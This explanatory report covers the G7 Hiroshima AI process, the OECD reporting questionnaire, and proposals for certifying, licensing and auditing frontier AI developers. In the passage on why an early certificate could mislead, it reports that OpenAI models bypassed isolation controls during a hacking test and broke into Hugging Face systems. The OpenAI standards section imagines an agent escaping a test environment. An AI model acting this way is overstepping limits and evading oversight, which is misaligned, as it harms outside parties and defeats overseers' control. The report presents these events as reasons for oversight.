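# The G7 Hiroshima process and proposals for international safety certification of advanced AI developers

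## What certification, licensing and mutual recognition mean

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima process on advanced artificial intelligence in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. The process has produced guiding principles, a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire through which those organisations publish how they apply the Code. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs the questionnaire. Some researchers and company heads want more than published reports, and one proposal is a safety certificate for AI developers that an assessor in one country could issue and other countries would accept. No such certificate appears to exist as of early December 2026.

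The proposals address who should check a company's claim that it develops its AI safely, what standard they should check it against, and why other countries should trust the result. Makers of toys, kettles and bicycle helmets have faced the same questions for decades. Writers on AI policy have borrowed their terms, often loosely, so it helps to see them applied to a simple product first.

### A bicycle helmet crosses a border

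Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes children's bicycle helmets and wants to sell them in the United States. To know what counts as a safe helmet, it needs a standard, a document that sets out rules or characteristics for repeated use. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a water pipe to explain the difference between performance and design standards. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and lets the maker choose the material, while a design standard may require copper of a given gauge. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that most standards are voluntary but can become binding if policymakers refer to them in regulation. The helmet requirement is binding from the start because it is a rule of the US Consumer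 Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

The factory could simply announce that its helmets meet the rule. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary published by the two main international standards bodies, calls such a statement a declaration, meaning that the supplier vouches for its own product. Self-declaration has some value, and Carnahan and Phelps find that it is generally used where a faulty product would do little harm, or where the authorities can punish offenders and take bad goods off the market.

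American law requires more for children's products. A CPSC-accepted laboratory must test the helmet, and the maker or importer then issues a Children's Product Certificate, as CPSC's *Third-Party Testing Laboratory Accreditation* explains. The name is slightly misleading, because certification in the ISO/IEC sense is a statement by a third party that specified requirements are met, and a third party must be independent of the supplier and have no interest as a user. A certificate signed by the maker is a declaration supported by independent tests. The Energy Star label on American appliances is closer to certification in the ISO/IEC sense, since that programme relies on independent certifiers.

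Accreditation is meant to give people reason to trust the laboratory. It is a formal statement, again by a third party, that a testing or certifying body is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the laboratory to be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, with a scope that names each CPSC rule or test method for which it wants acceptance. Accreditation for testing cribs therefore does not cover helmets. Some laboratories are not fully independent. CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* describes "firewalled" laboratories, which belong to the manufacturer and work under extra safeguards against undue influence.

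The CPSC requires the accreditor of the laboratory in Taiwan to have signed the mutual recognition arrangement of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), whose members evaluate one another and accept one another's results. The CPSC therefore does not need to send its own inspectors to the laboratory. According to ILAC, the arrangement saves the regulator's limited resources and spares importers a second round of tests.

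Mutual recognition means that one country accepts assessments carried out in another. Carnahan and Phelps distinguish a mutual recognition *agreement*, which governments conclude, from a mutual recognition *arrangement*, which accreditors or certifiers can set up among themselves. Neither requires the countries to have the same rules. The laboratory in Taiwan tests the helmet against the American rule, and the United States accepts the test without having to accept Taiwan's view of what a safe helmet is. Mutual recognition would therefore not by itself settle disagreements about AI rules.

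Conformity assessment is the general term for these activities. ISO/IEC define it as the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, whether by declaration, testing, inspection, audit or certification.

A licence is a government permission without which an activity is unlawful, as with driving a car or running a nuclear reactor. Nobody in the helmet example holds one, since the CPSC accepts laboratories but does not approve each helmet before sale. A certificate is only a statement, and ISO/IEC note that it carries no legal guarantee of its own. If a law forbids selling a product without a certificate, the manufacturer may notice little difference from a licence. But an assessor applying a standard still makes the decision, rather than an official exercising the power of the state.

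### Audits and evaluations

People often confuse AI evaluations with audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it will help a user to write malicious software. An audit examines whether a developer does what a standard, a law or its own policy requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, to cover the study of organisations as well as models, but the narrower meaning distinguishes it from auditing. An evaluator needs access to the model, while an auditor may also need training records, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff.

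The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have already tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that these tests identified safety problems which the developers then addressed. This testing is not certification. Carnahan and Phelps state that testing only produces information about whether an object meets requirements. Someone must still review the results, decide whether the object meets the requirements, and attest to that decision.

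ISO/IEC specify that the requirements an audit checks against must be fixed before it begins. This is a problem for the most capable AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* found in 2024 that the standards bodies had worked mostly on terminology and on AI in general, with much less tailored to frontier models, and that they typically revise a standard every five years. Where no outside standard exists, an auditor can use the company's own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors use such policies together with regulations and industry best practice. An audit against the company's policy alone can establish whether the company follows the policy, but not whether the policy is adequate.

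### Four things one might certify

"Certified safe" means little unless it is clear what was certified. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot certified under a standard that covers only the cord, which gives a buyer no information about the heating element. With AI, the object certified could be a company's management system, a single model, a deployed system with its safeguards, or a country's regulatory regime.

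A management system is the way an organisation runs the connected parts of its business to reach its objectives. The certifier checks that the company has the required kinds of policies and procedures, then audits whether staff follow them, within a stated scope. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard for AI. (ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates; its *Conformity assessment* refers companies to outside bodies for certification.) A certified developer can claim that it has an orderly process for managing AI risks, but not that a particular model is safe or has even been tested. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not amount to compliance with the EU's AI Act, because the certification concerns the organisation, while the Act's assessment concerns individual systems.

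A certificate for a single model would be closer to a helmet's safety certificate. An assessor would state that a particular version, on a given date, met set thresholds on specified tests. This is more specific, and it may be what most people imagine when they hear of AI certification. But it would not cover how well the company guards the model against theft, or what its staff do with it before release. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a mistake to assess one part and treat it as the whole, and they argue that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to the public.

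Most users interact with a model only as part of a deployed system, in which the developer has surrounded it with filters, monitoring, access rules and perhaps tools for searching the web or running code. Certifying this system would mean stating that all of it, safeguards included, met the standard in the form the public uses. The certificate would not cover a version with fewer guardrails that the developer supplies to selected customers, or a stolen copy run without any. It would also go out of date quickly. A helmet on sale is the same as the one the laboratory tested, but developers keep changing models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certifiers can address this through surveillance, the systematic repetition of checks to keep a certificate valid, and can suspend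 or withdraw the certificate. AI systems would need these checks far more often than most goods do.

Finally, certification could apply to a country. Under this jurisdictional certification, an international body would examine whether a state has adequate rules for AI developers and enforces them. The certificate would attest to the regulator's work and leave the oversight of individual companies to the regulator, so a certified country could still contain a careless developer. The closest thing so far is a ranking, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI governance. One of its indicators is whether the national accreditation body has signed a mutual recognition arrangement under ILAC or its sister organisation, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). The ranking relies on public searches for its indicators on cross-border recognition and enforcement,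 rather than on inspections agreed to by governments.

### Who the developers are, and why other countries care

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art, so the group changes as the technology advances. Three of the best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American, and their executives joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch at the Evian summit in June 2026. China, which is not a G7 member, has its own developers.

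Customs officers can stop a helmet at a port, but an AI model runs in data centres and people use it over the internet, so a company that releases one at home can offer it in dozens of countries on the same day. Other businesses then build products on the model, and any flaw in it carries over into those products. Citizens, banks and hospitals in Italy or Canada may therefore come to rely on a system that nobody under their government's authority has examined.

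Advanced AI models are ordinarily available worldwide, but that availability depends on decisions by the developer and its home government. In June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, and the G7 began to discuss a scheme to give "trusted partners" access. Other countries therefore have reason to want a say, or at least reliable information.

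### A reporting system, and four views of what should follow

The Hiroshima process supplies some of that information. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the Reporting Framework in May 2026 and described it as the only global framework through which companies report on their efforts to promote safe AI. A company's report is a first-party account of its own practices. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* limits the secretariat to checking that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, so the secretariat does not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD also states on its page of published reports that recognition under the process's brand does not certify compliance with the Code of Conduct.

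People hold roughly four views on whether to add anything, and what. Some would stop at common standards and public reporting. The G7's digital ministers took a step in that direction in October 2026, when they agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. At Evian, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had called for an international forum with shared testing standards, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a US-led coalition to set the rules. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, which relays these positions from a CNBC report, does not make clear whether either body would certify anyone.

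Others would use a certification chain like the helmet's for AI, with private assessors. Brundage and colleagues propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation. They want to keep companies from assessing themselves without relying entirely on governments that may lack the expertise. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that certification could also give regulators in different countries a common basis for trust even when their rules differ, though the ILAC and IAF networks would first have to extend their recognition to AI.

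A third group holds that the stakes call for state licensing, under which a developer would need official approval before training or releasing a model above some threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects that national regimes may at some point require advance approval for the largest training runs. The paper also supports a version of the fourth view, which favours an international body. It proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that inspects nuclear sites, to write standards and audit compliance. In other versions, the body would certify countries and leave companies to their own governments. These approaches can be combined. For example, a state could grant licences based on private audits, and an international body could then examine how well the state does it.

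## What the Hiroshima process asks of developers and what they have reported

A certifier needs a text to check companies against and evidence of what the companies do. The Hiroshima process already provides a version of both, in a Code of Conduct backed by every G7 government and in the answers companies have published since 2025 about how they apply it. The Code could support a certificate only if it is precise enough, and the answers only if outsiders can rely on them.

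### From the Hiroshima summit to a reporting system

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 7 September their digital ministers met online and adopted an interim statement. The Japanese Cabinet Office's summary of the meeting, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), lists transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness and security among the ministers' shared concerns. The ministers agreed that an international code for developers was urgent and outlined principles on which to base it. The leaders released the finished principles and the Code in October 2023.

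The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* calls on organisations to follow the principles while governments develop more lasting and detailed rules. Each jurisdiction may apply the principles in its own way, so countries with or without a binding AI law can claim to be carrying them out.

They also promised proposals for "monitoring tools and mechanisms" to keep organisations accountable. After Japan's presidency ended, they renewed the promise in the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, but only for organisations that committed voluntarily. At the G7's request, the OECD developed the Reporting Framework, under which companies report on themselves. It launched the framework at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The Hiroshima process itself began earlier, although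 the French government has since written that it began at that summit.

### The eleven actions

The Code's 11 actions follow the 11 guiding principles. In short, the G7 asks developers to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, before and after release, using both internal tests and independent external ones;
2. look for vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release, and deal with them;
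3. publish what their systems can and cannot do and which uses are appropriate, with a transparency report for each significant new release;
4. share information about incidents and dangerous capabilities with other developers, governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance, risk management and privacy;
6. protect their models, algorithms, servers and datasets against intruders and disloyal insiders;
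7. mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
8. give priority to research and investment that reduce societal, safety and security risks;
9. give priority to systems that address the world's greatest challenges, such as the climate crisis, global health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, use them;
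11. manage the quality of their training data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

An assessor could easily check some of these items, such as whether a company published a transparency report with its last major release, or whether a watermark survives cropping, which a laboratory could test. Other items would be almost impossible to assess. Nobody can say how much work on the climate crisis would satisfy the ninth item, and a company could do a great deal of that work while guarding its models badly.

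The safety items in the Hiroshima principles state goals but set no thresholds for meeting them. The governments ask for "robust" security controls without naming the kind of attacker that the controls should withstand. They also rule out systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security, and human rights" but do not define a substantial risk.

The wording is vague partly because the principles cover universities, charities and public bodies as well as companies, and the G7 wants each to act in proportion to the risks it creates. Detailed test thresholds would have suited few of them and might have gone out of date within a year. But the vagueness means somebody would have to write a much more exact standard before a certifier could use the Code.

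### The second version of the questionnaire

The OECD announced a pilot of the revised questionnaire in Tokyo in March 2026 and launched version 2.0 in late May, around the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026), an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists the questionnaire's seven themes, which together cover all 11 actions: risk identification and evaluation; risk management and information security; transparency reporting; organisational governance and incident management; content authentication and provenance; research and investment; and "advancing human and global interests".

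Several questions now combine tick-boxes with space for a written description. The boxes make it easier to count how many organisations report a given practice than when companies answered mostly in prose, and the text describes how each one carries it out. The totals still have to be read with care because they are based on organisations' own claims. If 20 organisations tick a box for external testing, one may have hired a specialist team for two months and another may have asked a consultant to try the product for an afternoon.

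The new version also covers more kinds of organisation. According to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, companies that build models, companies that build applications on them and "deployers", who put finished systems to use, no longer all answer the same questions. A year after the first questionnaire, the OECD added questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in software on their own. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said at the launch that the simpler format was meant to attract small firms with fewer resources.

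This makes sense if the aim is to spread good habits. A hospital that uses a chatbot has risks to manage and can learn from how others manage theirs. The benefit for overseeing frontier developers is less obvious. A small firm that adapts another company's model adds to the number of participants, but it cannot report how the original developer tested the model or who might steal it.

The OECD's secretariat checks whether a report is complete, but not whether it is true. Companies can submit at any time, and the OECD invites them to update their reports once a year, as IT-Online reported at the launch. A developer that releases several models in a year may therefore have a report online that predates most of them.

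### What an answer about testing leaves open

The first action covers testing. The governments ask developers to use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures", such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. They also ask developers to fix what the tests reveal, so that their systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", and to try to keep a traceable record of their datasets, processes and decisions.

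The questionnaire covers red-teaming mainly under risk identification and evaluation. Suppose a developer ticks a box to say that outsiders red-team its models. In the space below, it writes that before each major release, specialists try to get the model to help with a cyberattack, and its engineers fix the weaknesses they find. This answer would pass the secretariat's check, and it could also be honest.

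An assessor would first want to know who the specialists were. The G7 asks for independent testers but does not define independence. Specialists who depend on the developer for most of their income, or who need its permission to publish, might not count as third parties under the ISO/IEC definition.

The assessor would need to know whether the specialists tested the public version with its filters or the model without them, and whether they had two days or two months. Testing without filters would reveal more about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The assessor would also need to see the full results, including the attacks that succeeded, and to confirm that the version tested was the version released. If the engineers corrected a weakness, somebody should have repeated the attack afterwards.

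The assessor would also have to ask which test results would have stopped the release. Without a limit set beforehand, a developer can run excellent tests, find something alarming, release the model anyway and still answer the questionnaire accurately. The phrase "unreasonable risks" does little to set such a limit, since the developer decides what is reasonable.

Checks after release would be even harder, because the G7 only encourages organisations to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents". An assessor might find very little on file and no clear breach to report. A developer that had kept the traceable record described under the first action would be far easier to examine, because the assessor could follow a decision from the test result to the meeting that approved the release. The published answer does not include this record, much of which would be confidential. However,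 publishing the answer makes the claim public, so employees and rival companies can dispute it.

### Pledges and reports

Nineteen organisations, seven of them Japanese companies, filed the first reports in April 2025. The OECD had published 25 reports by the end of that year. Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues count 31 reports submitted for version 2.0 between June and September 2026.

The 31 organisations are six more than the 2025 total of 25. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) gave an increase of 12 because it compared the 31 with only the first batch of 19. It attributed the whole increase to developers abroad, since seven of the organisations were Japanese companies both times. Neither figure is a clean measure of growth, because the new questionnaire is easier to complete and open to more kinds of organisation. Alliancy had called the first year's 25 reports a modest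 result for a project of the major economies, and 31 does not change that picture very much.

More organisations have made pledges than have reported. When the digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the press reported that 56 organisations had joined, but accounts differed on who they were. Clubic (2026), a French technology site, described them as 56 French companies and organisations. Tunisie Focus' *Le groupe du G7 adopte une déclaration commune* reported 56 new companies, including Mistral AI and the American companies Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

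The declaration that the G7 (2026) ministers adopted that day does not settle the matter, because the ministers welcomed "significantly broader private sector engagement" without giving a number or a nationality. The French presidency's press kit has no figure either. The international reading has better support. The companies that Tunisie Focus names cannot all belong to a French group, and IT-Online reported that "more than 50 companies" pledged at the OECD launch to complete the questionnaire, with no mention of France. Clubic may have had some basis for its version, since it also reported that France had recruited among its own businesses before turning to its G7 partners. A large French contingent is therefore quite possible.

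If 56 organisations pledged to report and all 31 reports came from them, 25 had not filed by the end of September. The shortfall is larger if some of the reports came from other organisations. It is too early to say that these pledges were broken, because the OECD accepts reports continuously and will use those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next full analysis. Organisations that miss that date face no penalty.

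The totals are also a poor measure of participation by frontier developers, of which there are perhaps a dozen. Thirty-one reports might include nearly all of them or only a few, and that matters more for safety than whether the total is 31 or 56. A pledge from Google or OpenAI matters because of what those companies build, but the scheme gives a report from a small software firm the same standing. Any frontier developer may also decline to file, or file once and then stop.

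### What the OECD has learned from the reports

The OECD analysed the 2025 reports in *How are AI developers managing risks?*. Summing up the first year at the launch of version 2.0, Masaki said companies were increasingly formalising their risk management, governance structures and internal controls. Alliancy adds that the OECD saw significant differences between companies in maturity and approach.

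Both observations are plausible, and the second is more useful to anyone designing a certificate. If the companies willing to describe their practices in public already differ a good deal, a single standard would either be easy for the best of them to meet or exclude many of the others. The finding about formalisation needs more caution because it rests on what companies wrote about themselves, and those that volunteer to report are likely to be the ones with good practices to describe. A formal process may also be weak. An organisation with a risk committee, minutes and a written policy can still release a model that its own testers had warned about.

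In November 2026, Rendtorff-Smith and colleagues published the first article in a series on the new reports. The next will cover how organisations govern AI agents. They regard the reports as evidence of how organisations turn commitments into practice. The reports are better evidence of what an organisation chooses to describe, such as the name of its safety committee or the kinds of test it runs, than of whether the committee has ever stopped anything, since few companies would volunteer that it had not.

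Researchers could test the reports by comparing them with other records. For example, if a company reports that it shares information about incidents, they could look for incidents that became public by other routes and check whether the company had disclosed them. The tick-boxes should make such comparisons easier, because companies have to give definite answers about particular practices. The OECD's procedure does not include comparisons of this kind.

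### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Japan has set up two wider groups around the process. The Friends Group, which dates from May 2024, consists of governments that support the spirit of the Hiroshima process. It had 66 members in March 2026 and 70 by August (69 countries and the European Union). The Partners' Community is for companies and other organisations. It grew from 38 members in March to 52 in October, and one of the newest is AI Assurance, a Japanese company.

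The two groups met in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records 190 participants, with delegations from 34 Friends Group members and Brazil as an observer. Ministers came from nine countries, including Cambodia, Laos, Peru and Norway. The World Bank announced an academy to build AI skills in the Global South.

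The meeting produced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026, a list of initiatives that members would undertake voluntarily over the following year to advance AI governance and the use of AI in society. The plan does not oblige members to regulate developers or to accept one another's assessments. Still, the 70 governments and regional bodies involved far outnumber the G7, and many represent countries where people use advanced AI built by companies elsewhere. If the process ever produced a certificate, these governments would be natural candidates to recognise it.

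A company can belong to the Partners' Community without filing a report, and 春夏冬 points out that a longer list of friendly countries does not by itself get more developers to answer the questionnaire. Hayashi Yoshimasa, then Japan's internal affairs minister, called at the Tokyo meeting for "collaboration, implementation, and action", but so far the growth has mostly been in the number of supporters.

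### The ministers' texts of May and October 2026

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and wanted more from the process. *Présidence française du G7 filière numérique* (2026), the French government's press kit for the May meeting, observed that international discussion had shifted from safety towards innovation since 2023 and 2024. It praised the EU's binding AI law and argued that its protections should now extend beyond Europe, so that no company would gain from looser rules elsewhere.

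The declaration that the ministers adopted on the same day does not mention certificates, audits or licences. The ministers promised "a pro-innovation approach" to risks, commended the revised Reporting Framework and recognised it as a key platform for making methods of risk assessment and reporting more coherent. They also agreed to open discussions with the OECD and a network of government testing bodies on making frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. France's G7 partners include the United States, where the federal government has opposed heavy regulation, so the difference between the press kit and the declaration is not surprising.

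Discussions at the leaders' summit in Evian in June included a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to American models. The digital ministers met again online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of minors. On AI security, the French presidency issued a chair's statement rather than a joint declaration like the one in May.

春夏冬 describes the statement using the Japanese ministry's provisional translation. The statement divides the risks into two groups: cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control over a model, and malicious use in cyberattacks or in the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers' May declaration had mentioned design flaws, vulnerabilities and misuse, but not loss of control. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before and during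 a model's deployment and placement on the market. That wording closely follows the first of the 2023 principles.

In October the ministers did not propose a new institution to carry this out. The statement describes it as useful to draw on existing work, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts, and gives several examples:

- the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which is the network of testing bodies mentioned in May;
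- the standards organisations, in particular ISO and IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC (the last two are European);
- the OECD's working group on AI governance;
- the Hiroshima Reporting Framework.

A certification scheme would need most of these functions, including tests, standards and some way for developers to disclose what they do. But the statement does not connect them. For instance, the ministers did not ask the standards organisations to turn the Code into auditable requirements, or ask the testing bodies to check the answers companies give the OECD.

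The statement also mentions a dedicated high-level group, which could coordinate the G7's work if a serious and fast-moving development cut across several fields. Separate G7 channels for digital policy, cybersecurity, financial cyber risk and foreign affairs now each deal with part of the subject. The group is one of several options members could consider, and they have not decided to set it up. If they did, it would coordinate governments and would not assess companies.

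Jiji Press described the meeting somewhat more firmly, as an agreement to strengthen cooperation. It added that the ministers had discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI, at a time when unauthorised access to Japanese companies' computers had risen sharply. The ministers agreed only to consider common methods of risk assessment, and they had already promised discussions on much the same subject in May. Adopting common methods would be a real step towards countries accepting each other's assessment results.

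春夏冬 argues that the preference for existing work gives Japan an advantage. Governments building a new international body would have to argue from the start about its design and leadership, whereas Japan can offer a framework it already helps run. The same reasoning may explain why the Hiroshima process keeps reappearing in G7 texts. It already exists, companies have filed reports under it, and governments can praise it without giving anything up.

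Six governments have since gone further outside the G7. On 9 November 2026 they and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, signed the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They named the Hiroshima process among the efforts that had laid the groundwork. They undertook to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They also committed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

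Independent evaluation against a recognised standard is much closer to certification than anything in the Reporting Framework. The signatories did not say who would accredit the evaluators or whether one country would have to accept another's results. Of the G7 countries, only Canada and France had signed by that day, and neither Google nor Amazon was among the ten companies. The declaration remains open to new signatures.

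## The case for common standards and public reporting without a certificate

The signatories to these texts did not agree to a certificate, and there are good reasons for that. Before a certifier can pass or fail a developer, somebody must decide what counts as passing. Engineers can test a helmet by putting it on a dummy head, dropping it onto an anvil and measuring the shock, but there is no agreed equivalent for testing whether people could keep control of an AI system that does its own research.

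Even developers that want such tests have trouble specifying them. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check.

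A report can be useful before anyone settles these questions. The developer describes what it tested and what happened, and outsiders can argue about whether that was enough. Regulators who read 20 such reports may learn which tests find problems, and write a better standard later. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly urges governments to agree on safeguards now and strengthen them as they gain experience.

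An early certificate could also mislead people. In July 2026, during an internal test of their hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who had visited in June might well have found those controls in place and signed the certificate. A report by OpenAI in June could have been just as falsely reassuring, but readers would have known that OpenAI wrote it. A hospital with no AI specialists is likely to trust a certificate more than a company's own account, and is less able to check what the certificate is based on.

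Voluntary texts are also supposed to attract more signatories, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 20 countries asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and "enable verification". Only six governments signed the voluntary Paris call in November, though the comparison is not quite fair because agreeing to explore something commits a country to very little. A better argument is that the United States, where many of the frontier developers are, seems more open to voluntary agreements. On the day the 20 countries published their statement, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, but a week later he signed a voluntary accord with six American companies.

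### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

Public reports are hard to compare if every company describes its work in its own way. In its answers under the Reporting Framework, which the OECD publishes, OpenAI wrote that it "conducts a holistic assessment of potential risks" before deployment, a phrase that could describe almost any process.

In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI asks the United States to lead work on common measurements, common rules for reporting incidents, and a mechanism for fitting national and international standards together. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that the work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national industry bodies. It would build on the network of government AI institutes in ten other countries, including Kenya, India, Japan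 and the UK.

The proposal is largely about recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems doing more of the work of developing their successors. OpenAI suggests standards for measuring how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company, and for human oversight, including which automated research should trigger immediate human review. Its proposed incident standards would set common severity levels. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (Curi, 2026) reports an OpenAI official as saying that these standards should cover events in test settings as well as in the real world.

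Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment on a Friday evening, and engineers shut it down on Monday before it reaches any outside computer. One company might record this as a serious incident and another as a software fault. If both had to use the same severity levels and reporting threshold, a regulator could compare their reports and see whether escapes were becoming more common. Rival governments could use such a scale too. American and Chinese officials had discussed notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents the weekend before OpenAI published, and their governments could agree on what to report without letting each other's inspectors in.

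Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* lists three problems that OpenAI expects global standards to ease: fragmented national rules, collective action and uneven technical capacity. Collective action is a problem because a developer that spends months on safeguards can fall behind one that does not. Capacity matters because a small country may be unable to test a frontier model itself, but its officials could read results in a format they understood. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* adds that OpenAI wants secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to exchange warnings about new vulnerabilities.

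OpenAI says the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models", and that each government would decide whether to write them into its own law. It cites aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. Aviation is an awkward comparison, however, because national authorities use those standards to decide which aircraft may fly.

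OpenAI does not oppose all binding rules. It called for mandatory national safety rules earlier that month, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and its public policy agenda supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting and "enforceable accountability". The company has been more reluctant to give outsiders a veto. The evaluator in its June blueprint for a US federal framework cannot block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's provision-by-provision critique, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out.

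OpenAI has an obvious interest in rules that require it to disclose information but not to wait for permission. Its argument could still be right, and common severity levels would also be useful to a licensing authority. OpenAI says the standards should not favour any country, but other governments may worry that they would favour the United States, because OpenAI wants an agency of the US Commerce Department to coordinate them.

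### What companies and governments have promised

Voluntary promises about frontier AI have accumulated since 2024. At the AI summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

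This was a strong promise, but each company set its own limits and judged for itself whether it had stayed within them. The companies agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders were involved in assessing risks. They could also rewrite their frameworks. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line about what the company might do if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

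The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 provides for more outside checking. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. LaCasse calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, and reports that a White House task force has since agreed deadlines with the companies. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with third-party evaluators by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and independent compliance review committees by 31 January 2027.

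Nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses these dates. The standard that the outside auditors apply also matters, because if each company supplied its own, six companies could pass their audits by meeting six different sets of requirements.

Signatories of the Paris call made more specific commitments. Besides a common framework and independent evaluation, ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists commitments by developers to disclose known risks and build in ways to shut their models down. The evaluations would focus particularly on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control. The signatories would collect their published results in a public repository. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale damage,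 including cross-border damage.

Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list of signatories, taken from the Canadian government's announcement. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies signed, ranging from OpenAI and Microsoft to much smaller firms such as Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, as did four civil society organisations. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the governments, but Japan is not on that list. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), Japan's prime minister did take part in the meeting and stressed that countries could monitor models in different ways.

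The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit reported on the call, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions. But if the repository is created, outsiders will be able to see which signatories have published evaluations.

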